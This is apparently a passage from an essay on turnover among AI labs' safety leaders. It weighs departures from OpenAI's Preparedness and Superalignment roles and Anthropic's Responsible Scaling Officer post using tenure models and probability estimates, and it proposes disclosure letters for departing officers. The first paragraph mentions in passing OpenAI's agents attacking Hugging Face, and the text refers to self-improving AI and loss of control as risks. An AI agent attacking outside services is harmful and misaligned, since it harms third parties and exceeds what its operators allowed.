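The evidence for a reorganisation is stronger in Scandinaro's case than in the other two, because the safety teams had moved under Mia Glaese a few weeks earlier. Wired reported that move on 10 July, the day before OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have caused the move. It may, however, have influenced the decision about Scandinaro's post at the end of the month.

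In the memo announcing the change, Mark Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and had bigger problems coordinating its safety work than ever, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Those conditions could equally justify keeping one person in charge of preparedness. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the new structure as integrating safety more closely with research and model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

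The new division of preparedness work by subject resembles what OpenAI described in April 2025. The company spread the work across teams, brought in a single head in February 2026, and had no single head again by August. These changes suggest that OpenAI was unsure how to organise the work, whatever it thought of the people in charge.

Scandinaro gave up responsibility for a model's overall risk when he changed jobs, and there is no public statement on whether he wanted to. His new job may still be important. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* points out that self-improving AI is one of the dangers his old team was meant to anticipate, and Christiano considers it one of the main reasons to worry about losing control. Assigning a strong researcher to it full time would make sense.

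### Leike, Brundage and Robinson

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the company's Superalignment team, which worked on how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Both announced their departures on the same day in May 2024. Leike explained his resignation three days later, saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. He also said his team had struggled to get enough computing power, according to Jobs & Hire's *OpenAI Disbands Superalignment Team Responsible for Controlling AI Risks Amid Leadership Friction* (2024). Fortune later reported that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

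Salib (2024), writing for Lawfare, described Leike's resignation as an explicit protest. OpenAI disbanded his team the same week. Leike said publicly what the dispute was about, so his resignation is much better evidence of a dispute than anything known about the Preparedness post. But the dispute was over resources. Leike led a research team and had no veto over releases, so Altman did not need to overrule him to launch a model. The company could weaken his work by giving it too few chips.

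Leike also listed preparedness among the subjects that needed more attention. Mądry was running the Preparedness team at the time, so his team may have been short of support too. Leike's remark does not show that Mądry agreed with him or left for the same reason.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for such AI, and that he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish. OpenAI dissolved his team and moved its work elsewhere. He had no veto over releases either. His departure suggests that he thought he could be more useful outside OpenAI, but he did not claim that the company had ignored his advice on a particular model, and he was careful not to present it as worse than its competitors.

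Robinson's resignation in the autumn of 2026 bears more directly on the launch process. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI's culture was "broken" and that its reliance on trial and error was bound to cause failures. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should in principle have stayed and argued for change, but that the company was moving too fast for that to work. He had overseen a dozen safety reports, so he was well placed to see how OpenAI treated the evidence. However, overseeing a report is different from approving a release, and the published summaries of his essay do not describe a launch that he tried to stop.

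These three critics had all decided to leave OpenAI by the time they explained their decisions. The three heads of Preparedness all took other jobs inside the company, where public criticism would have been awkward and possibly damaging to them. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they were content.

An internal move can also be a step towards leaving. OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in early 2026, transferred the seven employees and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist", Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He had left by August. If Candela and Scandinaro are still in their new jobs in a few years, it will be easier to believe that they wanted those jobs.

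### Holders who stay

A safety officer who never disagrees with the chief executive should last as long as one who is secure enough to disagree, so a long tenure alone doesn't show that an officer has that security.

Consider three hypothetical officers at a company that launches four models a year:

| Officer | Share of launches opposed | Chance of removal after each objection | Chance of removal per launch | Expected time in post |
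|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5 years |
| Protected | 50% | 10% | 5% | 5 years |
| Outspoken but unprotected | 50% | 50% | 25% | 1 year |

The compliant officer and the protected officer would each last an average of 20 launches, so no one could tell them apart from their dates of service alone, although the protected officer objects five times as often. The outspoken officer would last only a year, the shortest of the three, but might do more good in that time than the compliant officer does in five years.

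Kolter seems better protected in his post, since he does not work for Altman and was still the committee's chair after it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. 凤凰网 reported in September that he had made no public comment on the recent safety incidents, but he keeps the committee's proceedings confidential, so outsiders can infer little from his silence about what he said in private.

Kaplan's case is harder to interpret because, as a co-founder, he would probably keep his position even if he often refused to approve models, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether he has ever refused one. McCandlish served as Responsible Scaling Officer for only about a year, but there is no sign of a dispute, and he remains one of the company's most prominent safety leaders.

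### How much three cases can show

Short tenures are common at OpenAI, which makes three in a row less suspicious. Besides Mądry, four employees sat on the Safety and Security Committee when the board created it in May 2024, and two of them had left the company by April 2025. If half of OpenAI's senior staff change jobs each year, any one of them has about a 41 per cent chance of doing so within nine months (1 − 0.5^0.75), and the chance that three in a row do so is about 7 per cent (0.41³).

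That is fairly unlikely for one post picked in advance, but people write about the Preparedness post partly because it changes hands so often. If OpenAI had ten comparable posts, the chance that at least one would have three short tenures in a row would be about 50 per cent (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Commercial jobs can be short too. CTech reports that Denise Dresser, whom OpenAI appointed to help expand its business with corporate customers, left after eight months.

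The turnover is only slight evidence that OpenAI drives out people who object to launches. There is stronger evidence about the post's authority. OpenAI released several major models over ten months without a Head of Preparedness, so it cannot have needed that person's consent. It also left the post empty, filled it and then redistributed its duties, and there is no sign that it needed agreement from anyone outside management.

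Later departures would be much easier to interpret if Anthropic and OpenAI asked anyone leaving a risk-governance post to write to the board's safety committee, and published the letter with sensitive details removed. A listed US company must already disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, and must give the director a chance to respond in a public letter. Anthropic's directors have been covered since its listing, and OpenAI's would be if it goes public. But a Responsible Scaling Officer or Head of Preparedness who is not a director can leave over a dangerous model without the company having to disclose the reason.
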